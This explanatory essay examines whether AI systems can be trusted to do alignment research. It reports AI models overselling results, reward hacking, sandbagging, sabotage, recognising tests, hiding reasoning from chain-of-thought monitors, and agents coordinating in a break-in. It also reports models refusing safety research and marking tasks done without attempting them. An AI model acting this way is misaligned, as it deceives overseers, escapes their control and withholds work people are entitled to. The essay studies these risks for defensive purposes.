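Suppose people start out thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and each study of it has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if it is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. A reassuring result is three times as likely if the model is safe, so it triples the odds of safety. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

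Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that in this case each study would come out reassuring with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is scheming. Then:

P(ten reassuring results, if safe) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

P(ten reassuring results, if scheming) = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0349

P(scheming, given ten reassuring results) ≈ 0.0349 / (0.349 + 0.0349) ≈ 0.091

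The chance of scheming is about 1 in 11, more than 5,000 times as high as before, although all ten studies produced exactly the same results.

| Evidence, all of it reassuring | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 1 in 59,000 |
| Ten studies that share a theory with a 10% chance of being false | 1 in 11 |
| A hundred studies that share that theory | 1 in 11 |
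| Two groups of five, each with its own theory and its own 10% chance | 1 in 94 |
| Ten studies that share a theory with a 1% chance of being false | 1 in 101 |

Another 90 studies of the same kind make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining risk is that the theory is false and the studies are useless. Testing the theory itself, or finding evidence that doesn't depend on it, helps far more. Africa reports that Carlsmith thinks a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) could rest on independent lines of evidence, and the two groups of five show why that would be valuable.

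The lines of evidence must be independent, but people may not be able to tell whether they are. Researchers can easily see when two papers use the same interpretability technique. They may not notice other links if they compare papers two at a time, because a link can involve a whole group of papers. Links can also change suddenly. If the next model learns to influence its own training, which researchers call *gradient hacking*, every study that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time.

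A company could ask an agent to pick the few most important studies. That would leave fewer links to trace, but people would have to trust the agent's choice. Specialists in safety cases have proposed drawing a network that shows which conclusions depend on which evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues think this might help. Such a network is useful for the links people know about, but it can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed.

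### Checking the paper and checking the process

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate work. *Output-focused* evaluation examines the work itself, as when a physicist reads a string theory textbook and checks its claims. *Process-focused* evaluation examines how people or AI systems produced it. Someone who can't follow the physics can still ask who wrote the textbook and whether other physicists reviewed it.

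Most checking combines examining the work with judging whether its producer can be trusted. A manager who reads an employee's code may catch accidental bugs but miss deliberately hidden ones, so her review is reliable only if she also has reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. Researchers usually have that kind of background knowledge about their colleagues but much less about AI systems, so they have to rely more on examining the output.

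Reading AI-produced research is an unreliable way to find its errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes controlled trials in which human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that experimenters had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little. Reviewers also disagree about which papers are good. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

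An AI reviewer can write excellent criticism of a paper and still miss the mistake that invalidates it. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of how correct, important and well supported its criticisms were, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer. But *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) also describes a 2025 test with 91 errors that authors had confirmed in their own published papers. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and at most 6.1% of the problems any model flagged were confirmed errors. Newer models may well do better.

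Automated reviewers can also overrate work by other AI systems. *MLReplicate* (2026) tested several automated research systems, and an automated reviewer accepted ten of their papers. Human experts who read those ten papers were much more critical.

Checking the research process as well makes a considerable difference. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two open-source systems that carry out a research project and write the paper. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen it in training. Neither system showed signs of looking at the test data while training its models. But both sometimes made up their own dataset or used only part of the one supplied, without saying so in the paper. Both also tended to select experiments with high scores on the test data, even when other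 results were weak, which can make a lucky result look like a good method.

Someone who read only the finished papers would probably have missed these problems. Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor look for such problems. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives later figures of 53.7% and 81.5%.

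AI companies can keep full logs of their own agents' work, so this is a fairly easy improvement to make. But even the better auditor is wrong almost one time in five. Luo and colleagues also set it to look for four known kinds of fault, which may not include the alien mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

The volunteers who reviewed the FARS papers also had the code, logs and raw data. They reported integrity problems, such as invented citations or results they couldn't verify, in 39 of the 140 papers they reviewed. These reports came mostly with low ratings. Reviewers who gave the lowest score flagged a problem 43.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% for those who gave the highest score that any paper received. Careless agents may write worse papers in every way, but reviewers may also search harder for problems in papers they already dislike. If so, a polished paper would get less scrutiny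 than it needs.

### Training on tasks that people can mark

People can also evaluate the process by studying how the AI researcher behaves on work they can check, and using this to predict how it will behave on work they can't. Suppose physicists can grade problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. If its skill carries over, that is some evidence that skill from level 2 would carry over to level 3. Carlsmith thinks researchers could learn a great deal from experiments like this, provided the model isn't deliberately misleading them.

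Developers could train AI systems on tasks that people can mark, then rely on *generalisation*, a model's ability to apply what it has learned to tasks it wasn't trained on. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn enough about honesty to design a better test. People can easily mark its predictions because the results already exist. But if the existing tests can't distinguish an honest model from one that is merely good at passing them, the model being trained will learn to predict a flawed measure, and its marks won't reveal the flaw.

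Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers could train models to write well, without a definition of good writing, because people recognise it when they see it and can rate it reliably. Developers don't have reliable ratings for the hardest judgements in alignment research, so the models' skill at writing is less reassuring about their research than some people think.

In the weak-to-strong study from April, the best method worked only half as well on coding as on mathematics. Wen and colleagues could see the difference only because they had the answers for both. Nobody would have the answers for a safety assessment, so a similar drop in performance could go unnoticed.

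Carlsmith also considers training a model to imitate one excellent researcher. If it produced what she would have produced, even on new problems, people could trust it about as much as they trust her. Nobody knows whether this would work, and there may be too little of her work to train on. Better interpretability would also help if it let researchers tell from a model's internal activity that it was trying its hardest to do good research, because they could then rely more on work they couldn't evaluate directly.

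### Debate between AI systems

*Scalable oversight* methods help people supervise work when it is too hard, or there is too much of it, for them to judge unaided. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has completed a whole quantitative social science project, which even an expert would find very difficult to judge directly. In a *debate*, one AI system defends the work and another attacks it. The attacker might claim that the agent left out inconvenient data. They then argue until the dispute comes down to something a judge can check, such as whether a particular line of code deletes certain records. Supporters hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that the honest side usually wins.

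*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on whether AI debates help people judge which answer is right. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about little-known developments in science and technology. In the basic version, each person chose an answer, read one debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, and their accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

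This is good evidence that debate helps people, but the judges' accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended not far above it. Accuracy rose to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers and gave more weight to the confident ones. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. Judges who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, so a company could act on confident verdicts and recheck the rest, though only 27.6% of the verdicts were that confident.

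Companies will want AI judges as well, since people can't judge millions of debates. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the AI judges already had a lot of knowledge about the subjects, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than people's.

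*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for mixed results like these. The study paired stronger AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, and debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Neither condition held in the other two. Debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong answers, the more serious kind of mistake in safety research. A single critique worked about as well as several rounds of argument. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

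Developers also hope to use debate in training, where a model can earn reward by fooling the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and no answer key. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution first, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

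That is a gain of only two points. It probably matters more that accuracy held up as training went on, because people without an answer key can't tell when a model's accuracy has started to fall.

The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left critics less room to explain their arguments. They think debate training will probably end up fooling the judge unless developers take measures like this one. People can notice that a critic always wins even if they don't know the right answers, but in safety research they could miss a subtler bias in the judge.

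Adding more AI judges helps less than it might seem, for the same reason that adding more studies did in the example of the ten. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ*, a panel of *K* judges is worth about this many independent ones:

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*)

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes, which is what a correlation of 0.44 between judges would produce. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Africa says that Google DeepMind's debate researchers also had juries whose members were too alike. Mixing different models may help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion improved panels of seven varied AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels made up of copies of one model tended to follow the majority whether or not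 it was right.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most successful debate experiments hid material from the judge that the debaters could read. Debate may have helped in those cases just by passing on that information. That could still be useful, because a person with an afternoon to read 10,000 pages of agent logs isn't much better off than a judge who can't see them.

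These experiments leave out the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues most. Even after a debate has narrowed the dispute, a judge may have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next real model, and experts could easily disagree. Debate also breaks a claim into steps of a logical argument, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods can't do this satisfactorily. They still think a hard judgement is worth splitting up if the smaller ones are easier to get right.

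### Condensing the research

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest *compactification*, in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies designed to capture its findings. People could then check the new studies thoroughly without reviewing all the earlier work. A second agent would see only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the old ones. The first agent would score higher when those predictions were more accurate, and developers could train on that score.

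If five studies replaced 500, people could rerun all five and look carefully for shared assumptions. But the score would depend on agreement with the original research, whether or not that research was right. If all 500 studies rested on a false theory, five new studies based on the same theory might predict their conclusions almost perfectly. With the numbers from the earlier example, the chance of scheming would still be about 1 in 11. People are more likely to notice and test the theory when reading five studies than when reading 500, and that may be the main benefit. So far, compactification is only a proposal.

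### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith argues that much alignment research is what he calls normal science, which people have a good record of judging. If an AI agent claims that a certain kind of training makes models deceptive, other researchers can repeat the training, change one part of it and see whether the claim holds. Experiments on AI systems also have some advantages over those in biology and physics, because they run at computer speed and researchers can examine and alter the inside of a model.

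AI systems could therefore start with empirical research and use much of it to improve the methods for checking other kinds of research. Carlsmith suggests several experiments in which the experimenters know the answer but the people doing the checking don't. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can reach those results with the model's help. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and count how many more mistakes readers find with AI assistance. They could also train a model only on text written before a certain date and ask it to forecast what happened next.

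Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build trustworthy AI researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He grants that assessing the safety of those AI researchers would still be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence. His view is fairly close to that of Bowkis and colleagues, who also want more experiments on oversight. They are more worried about the judgements inside ordinary empirical work, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read a transcript, because errors there can affect the final assessment without anyone noticing.

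The recent experiments give Carlsmith some support. Researchers have learned that logs make an auditor far more accurate, that a critic has to be better than the judge, and that long arguments can fool an AI judge. These lessons can improve the next round of checking. But they came from mathematics problems and factual questions with known answers, so people would again have to assume that they generalise, this time to safety assessments.

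Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment closer to the real task. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. Human reviewers find a quarter to a third of the errors planted in ordinary manuscripts, which would serve as a rough baseline. The most informative version would also hide a false assumption that several papers share, since reviewers who read one paper at a time are unlikely to find it.

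## What if the AI researcher cheats, holds back or sabotages the work?

An AI researcher could exaggerate what it has done, cheat to get a better score, hold back good work, or sabotage the research because it is scheming. Current models quite often exaggerate or cheat when a task is too hard. Tests have found little sign that they hold back or sabotage safety research of their own accord. But a scheming system would try to pass those tests, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

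### Four kinds of untrustworthy work

Suppose a company asks an agent to find a training method that makes a model more honest.

| Conduct | What the agent might do | Effect on the research | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | Run three of the five honesty tests and report that the method passed them all | People build on results that don't exist | Comparing the report with the logs |
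| Reward hacking | Train the model to use phrases that the tests happen to reward | The company adopts a method that raises the score but not the honesty | Tests the agent has never seen |
| Sandbagging | Find a good method and submit a mediocre one | Research slows, and people underestimate the agent | Much better work from the same agent after more training or under a different incentive |
| Sabotage | Submit a method that works in the tests and fails where nobody is testing | The company releases a dishonest model that it believes is honest | Independent teams repeating the work, or errors that keep favouring the same outcome |

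Training rewards an agent for work that looks successful, so it can learn to oversell its results and reward hack without having any goal beyond the current task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* defines scheming as covertly pursuing a hidden objective, and a system can cheat now and then without doing that. Catching an agent cheating is therefore only weak evidence that it is scheming.

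Even rare reward hacking can do a lot of damage, because research projects keep the methods with the highest scores. Suppose agents try 100 methods. Ninety-seven are genuine and raise the score on an honesty test by up to 10 points, while three exploit the test and raise the score by 20. The three hacks would rank above every genuine method.

Sandbagging is difficult to notice because nothing in the agent's work is false. The agent submits a mediocre method that does what the agent claims, so it passes every check. People may then decide that AI honesty is a hard problem, or that the agent isn't good enough to help much. They could end up waiting for an agent that can speed up safety research when they already have one and the time to use it is running out.

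### Cheating and false claims

Bowkis and colleagues cite two results on impossible coding tasks from the companies' system cards (reports on a model's abilities and safety). Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. According to OpenAI's card, the GPT-5.5 figure comes from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for scheming. On Apollo's task, GPT-5.4 lied in 7% of attempts and GPT-5.3 Codex in 10%. Apollo found no deception in its other tests of whether GPT-5.5 would conceal important information.

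The two percentages count different things, so they don't show which company's model is more honest. Both measure what models do when they are stuck, and the rates on ordinary work are probably much lower. But safety researchers often won't know whether a task is possible. If they ask an agent for a training method that removes deception with no side effects, such a method may not exist, and the agent may claim to have found one anyway.

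Newer models don't always behave better. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes takes "concerning actions" to get around obstacles, as Opus 4.6 did.

OpenAI later made considerable progress on this problem. In its test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An OpenAI research executive quoted in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) says the company took particular care to teach Astra to stay within the user's intentions. This suggests that training can reduce misconduct that developers know about, but it is much weaker evidence about misconduct that nobody has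 thought to test for.

### Tests for sandbagging

Apollo looked for sandbagging by giving GPT-5.5 reasons to do badly. In one test, the model had an incentive to score below 50% and still got 99.6% of the answers right. In one group of tests, GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that didn't sandbag on any task.

However, when GPT-5.5 had the incentive to score badly, 52% of its responses showed at least moderate awareness that this was an alignment test, and some called it a test of sandbagging or deception. Without the incentive, none did. The model may not have been inclined to hold back, or it may have recognised the test. Across all of Apollo's tests, it showed this kind of awareness in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4.

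### Tests for sabotage of safety research

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. The team adapted Petri to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and had each model act as a research assistant inside an AI company.

The team varied four things: the aim of the research, the method, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether the research would change the assistant itself. In one task, the assistant might write training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. It could sabotage the work by writing data that had little effect, and it might have a motive to do so if the data was for its own training.

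Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged a small share of the transcripts, but researchers read a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm. The models had usually given reasonable explanations for choices that weren't ideal. Because a clever saboteur would do the same, the team doesn't completely rule out sabotage, but its best guess is that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

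The models may also have recognised the test in some cases. On ordinary coding tasks, they could hardly tell the simulation from real use. Even the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise because the work was unusually sensitive. When the models reasoned before answering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

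A model's suspicion that it is being tested may matter less than it seems. Real research on a model's self-preservation would be just as sensitive, so the model might suspect a test there too and behave in the same way. This is reassuring if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. But Souly and colleagues accept that their tests could miss a model that would sabotage research only when it was almost certain that nobody would catch it.

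All four models are now well behind the most capable ones. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 was better at sabotage than earlier OpenAI models, and better than people on the hardest tasks for which Apollo had human results. If newer models don't sabotage research, lack of ability probably isn't the reason.

### Models that refuse safety work

The AISI tests did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. They sometimes argued that a model's self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances, that models should be able to report wrongdoing, or that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training without proper human oversight. The last argument is fairly good. Refusals depended mostly on the aim of the research. Overall, the models were no more or less likely to refuse when the research would change the assistant itself. GPT-5 did not refuse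 in this way.

AISI's researchers ran into the same behaviour in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text for their study because the research involved deception. In another project, a researcher had to explain in writing why the work was important before Sonnet 4.5 would help, and the early version of Opus 4.5 refused even with that explanation.

An open refusal does far less harm than sabotage, because people can see it and then rephrase the request or use another model. But they may not notice a refusal when an agent is working alone. In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often marked a task complete without attempting it, and sometimes started work only after two or three reminders.

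Anthropic has reduced how often its models refuse to help with safety research. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 refused 88% of simulated safety research tasks and Opus 4.7 refused 33%. That is still a high rate if the same model readily helps with capabilities research, because safety research could then fall behind even if no system was scheming.

### Agents acting together

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation would score them. The incident therefore looks more like large-scale reward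 hacking than a plot against people.

Having AI agents check each other's work is a weaker safeguard if the agents coordinate. Suppose five AI reviewers each have a 50% chance of reporting a fault. If they decide independently, the fault goes unreported about 3% of the time, but if they coordinate so that they all make the same decision, it goes unreported half the time.

During the training pause that followed, OpenAI tightened its isolation and network controls, expanded its monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. It kept one large training run on hold until 28 August.

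### Why scheming changes the analysis

Checking a random sample of an agent's work can reveal carelessness but may miss sabotage. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 pieces of research and reviewers check 50 at random. If 100 of the pieces contain careless errors, the sample will include about five of them, which gives the reviewers a fair idea of the error rate. A saboteur might need only one bad piece. The sample has a 5% chance of including that piece, or less if the agent can guess which pieces reviewers will check. The reviewers would also have to recognise a fault that the agent had designed to escape them.

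Some tests that catch reward hackers won't catch schemers. For example, a developer can leave an easy way to cheat and see whether the agent uses it, but a schemer may give up the extra reward to avoid revealing itself, as Carlsmith points out. He also notes that human review in physics and biology generally hasn't had to withstand much deliberate sabotage, so its good record is less reassuring when the researcher is an AI that might be scheming.

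Scheming can also make a system look less capable than it is. If an agent never produces a good interpretability method, people can't easily tell whether it is unable to or is holding back. Carlsmith thinks the size of this problem depends partly on the hypothesis that if people can check how well a system has done a task, they can probably get it to do the task as well as it can. He calls this "no sandbagging on checkable tasks". If the hypothesis is true, sandbagging is mainly a danger in conceptual work, where quality is harder to check. If it is false, even a score on a mathematics test may understate what a system can do.

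Safety research could also stall while capabilities research speeds up. Carlsmith's hope that problems with checking would slow both doesn't apply to a schemer, which could write excellent training code while doing subtly bad work on detecting deception. The quality of its code would then be little evidence about the quality of its safety work.

The danger is greatest when each model helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this plan works only if the first agent isn't scheming. If people are wrong about that agent, they can't rely on its evidence that the second one is safe, and the second will help to assess the third. Besides doing bad research, a scheming agent could try to copy itself out of the company's computers or manipulate the people it works with.

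### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

One of the best ways to tell deliberate misconduct from a mistake is to read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Bowkis and colleagues say misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models' intentions are often explicit there.

Chain of thought became a less reliable source of evidence with GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes underperform or sabotage a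 task without the company's monitors noticing.

These tests show what Astra can do under instruction, not what it tends to do. OpenAI believes Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Astra may have misbehaved less often, or monitors may have missed more of its misbehaviour. It is harder to tell which when a model reveals less in its reasoning. The test in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target is more convincing, because people can check that from the model's actions.

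Axios reports that Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. That should help with research, because much of it is complex, but an agent might need very little reasoning to leave out one inconvenient result. OpenAI takes the decline seriously and wants to develop checks that don't depend on the chain of thought, such as monitoring a model's internal activity.

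Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, a design that passes information through the same parts of the network several times, so a model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies, which they expected to copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

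### Carlsmith's three routes

Carlsmith describes three ways in which people could still get safe alignment research from AI systems.

**The first systems able to do alignment research at top human level might not scheme.** Carlsmith found this plausible in April 2025. He thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming, and he expected that if such systems arrived soon, developers would build them in much the same way. Scheming also requires a system to understand its own situation, make plans and have long-term goals, and an AI researcher working on limited tasks may not need these traits.

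Some people object that any AI system capable of serious science would scheme by default. They think such a system needs long-term goals, or eventually reflects on what it really wants and finds that it isn't what people want. Carlsmith replies that this view makes strong predictions about which kinds of science AI systems can do without scheming. Since then, models have solved research-level mathematics problems with no reported sign of scheming. This is evidence against the strongest version of the view, provided the tests for scheming can be trusted.

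The companies' own assessments also support this route. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the alignment risk from Fable 5, a more capable model, as very low. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.5 had the inclinations or the long-range autonomy needed to sabotage the company's internal research. But Carlsmith's argument from similarity has weakened since 2025, because agents now work for longer with less supervision and Astra's design differs from earlier models' designs. The evidence still favours this route for the next few models, though good behaviour in tests can't prove that a company is on it.

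Carlsmith thinks there are workable research directions for detecting or preventing scheming, and that AI systems could help with this work well before they can automate alignment research. For example, an agent could run thousands of variations of the AISI scenarios and look for the conditions in which a model's behaviour changes.

This route has become harder in some ways, because models recognise some tests and their reasoning reveals less. It is also hard to measure how well a detector works, because researchers mostly have to try it on models they have trained or told to misbehave, and a system that learned to scheme by itself might look different. Companies also make ordinary mistakes. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors were a significant risk with that model, but admitted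 its standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

Prevention looks more promising than detection because developers have already trained models out of several kinds of misconduct. In those cases, though, they could see the misconduct and measure whether it stopped. If training only taught a scheming model to hide better, the measurements might look just as good.

**People could try to get useful work from a scheming system.** Carlsmith thinks this should scare people, and that a company considering it should first look for another plan, such as holding back capabilities. To make it work, people would need checks good enough to catch deliberate sabotage, ways to get the system to do its best, and security that blocks its other dangerous options. They would also need to treat the arrangement as temporary and use the research to build systems they know aren't scheming.

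Getting safety research from a scheming AI could work for some tasks. A schemer's motives hardly matter when it writes formal proofs that software can check, and repeatable experiments are also a reasonable prospect. Carlsmith is less hopeful about conceptual research, because people would have to judge the arguments without being able to trust their source. An overall safety assessment for the next model depends on such arguments, and it is also the work a schemer would have most reason to corrupt. Thorough checking would also take a lot of human time, losing much of the speed that makes automated research attractive.

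A company can't be sure which of these situations it is in. If it believes its system isn't scheming, it can reasonably use lighter checks for most of the research. But it should still use checks that would catch sabotage on the few results it will use to decide whether to trust the next model.

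## When could people hand the research over to AI systems?

People could reasonably hand safety research over to AI systems once the systems were at least as capable and trustworthy as the researchers they replaced. Nobody has yet shown that a current system meets both conditions. Companies can assess a system's ability much as they assess job applicants. Trustworthiness is much harder to establish, because after a hand-off people would no longer follow the work closely enough to discover that they had misjudged it.

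### Assistance, delegation and hand-off

An AI system *assists* when a researcher decides what to do and checks each result. People *delegate* a task when they let the system do it without close checking but still judge how much to rely on the result. *Hand-off* happens when people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. For example, a team testing a model for deception might ask an agent to plot the results, which is assistance. The team might delegate running the tests and reading the transcripts. If the agent concludes that the model is safe, and the team accepts this because none of its members could tell whether the agent was wrong, the team has handed the work over.

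A company doesn't have to hand research over to an AI system just because the system is as good as the best human researchers. Excellent scientists have colleagues who repeat their experiments, and a company could supervise an excellent AI researcher too. The main difficulty is the volume of work. In "How might we safely pass the buck to AI?" (February 2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer imagines agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. Even if checking each one took a person only ten minutes, the company would need more than 200 full-time checkers. Clymer expects people's influence to decline gradually, so a researcher may still be approving all the work long after she can no longer notice problems in it.

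Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. A company hands off trust when its AI systems could do serious harm and it relies on them to choose not to. It hands off decisions when the systems make the choices in practice, even if a person still signs off on them. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone predicting whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

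Kokotajlo expects companies to hand off trust to AI systems too early, while the danger is still high, and to hand off decisions too late, when people mostly slow things down. One commenter found the idea of handing off trust hard to define, because the employees of almost any company could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody would normally say that the shareholders had handed trust to them. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight remains and how many independent checks there are. That seems a better question for research, since a company can answer it by planting errors and seeing whether its staff find them.

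### Clymer's three strategies

Clymer asks whether handing over the research would be safer than keeping people in charge, not whether it would be safe. People leak secrets, make mistakes and stop paying attention to alarms, so removing them could sometimes reduce the risk. He would require the AI system to be more capable than the people it replaces at everything the job involves, and more trustworthy, meaning that it will keep behaving as safely as it did in tests.

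This comparison can set a low bar. If a company were so rushed that its own staff supervised the work badly, an AI system could do better and still be very dangerous.

Clymer describes three jobs that a company could hand over. The evidence it would need depends on the job:

| Strategy | What the AI system does | What the company would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| One-time hand-off | Finishes the whole job of building a safe superintelligence | The system will stay trustworthy through years' worth of research, including work on systems far more capable than itself |
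| Iterated hand-off | Builds a somewhat more capable successor, which takes over | The system can build and test one trustworthy successor, and the successor can do the same |
| AI adviser | Judges whether people should hand either job over to it | The adviser is honest, has good judgement and has considered the right questions |

He thinks iterated hand-off is the most promising way to reach much more capable systems, but would prefer a company to combine the strategies. An adviser's opinion isn't enough, because people who don't understand the job can't tell whether the adviser has thought about what matters.

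Clymer expects ability to be relatively easy to check and borrows three methods from hiring. Experts can interview the system, as they will anyway when they ask it for advice. They can also watch it work and see how often their changes improve the results. As a substitute for a CV, developers could leave all AI research from 2024 and 2025 out of a system's training data and see how much of it the system rediscovers. Such tests would be expensive, so companies could run only a few. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected the two conference papers, which suggests that agents in mid-2026 would not have passed a test of ability.

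Clymer offers four arguments for trusting AI systems with the research. The simplest is that if a system behaves well in tests that resemble the job, and isn't faking, it would be odd for its behaviour to change when the job starts. A commenter replied that a kind musician put in charge of the economy could do terrible damage without faking his kindness. Clymer answers that companies must test for skill separately and can tell AI systems not to do things people would obviously dislike. This answers the objection, but no practical test closely resembles a job that would take people years.

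Another argument relies on AI systems controlling each other. A company could arrange its monitors so that several systems would have to misbehave at about the same time to escape notice. Clymer compares the systems to the officials and officers who hated Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's dictator, but for years failed to coordinate against him. AI systems may coordinate more easily, because copies of one model can predict each other's behaviour. Clymer considers this kind of control brittle and wants it only as a second layer of protection.

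A company could also have a supervised AI system do several years' worth of work on whether to hand the research over, ending the project when more work seemed unlikely to change the answer. People would read parts of the logs and ask whether the system had considered particular objections. A separate team would plant sabotage to test whether these checks catch it. The argument for handing over would therefore be only as reliable as people's ability to find hidden faults, which so far is poor.

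Finally, developers could give AI systems reasons to behave, such as a share in the company's success or payment for reporting other systems' misconduct. Clymer thinks this would cost little. It would work only if the systems believed the company would pay and didn't all share the same goal, since systems that did would gain more by helping each other.

### What Redwood Research would ask for

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a larger hand-off, in which AI systems also deal with threats from outside the company and decide when to build more capable successors. Such systems would need to be about as good as top human experts at safety research and strategy. They would also need good judgement on questions where nobody finds out for a long time whether an answer was right. They could make up for some weaknesses with speed and numbers, so they wouldn't have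 to beat people at everything.

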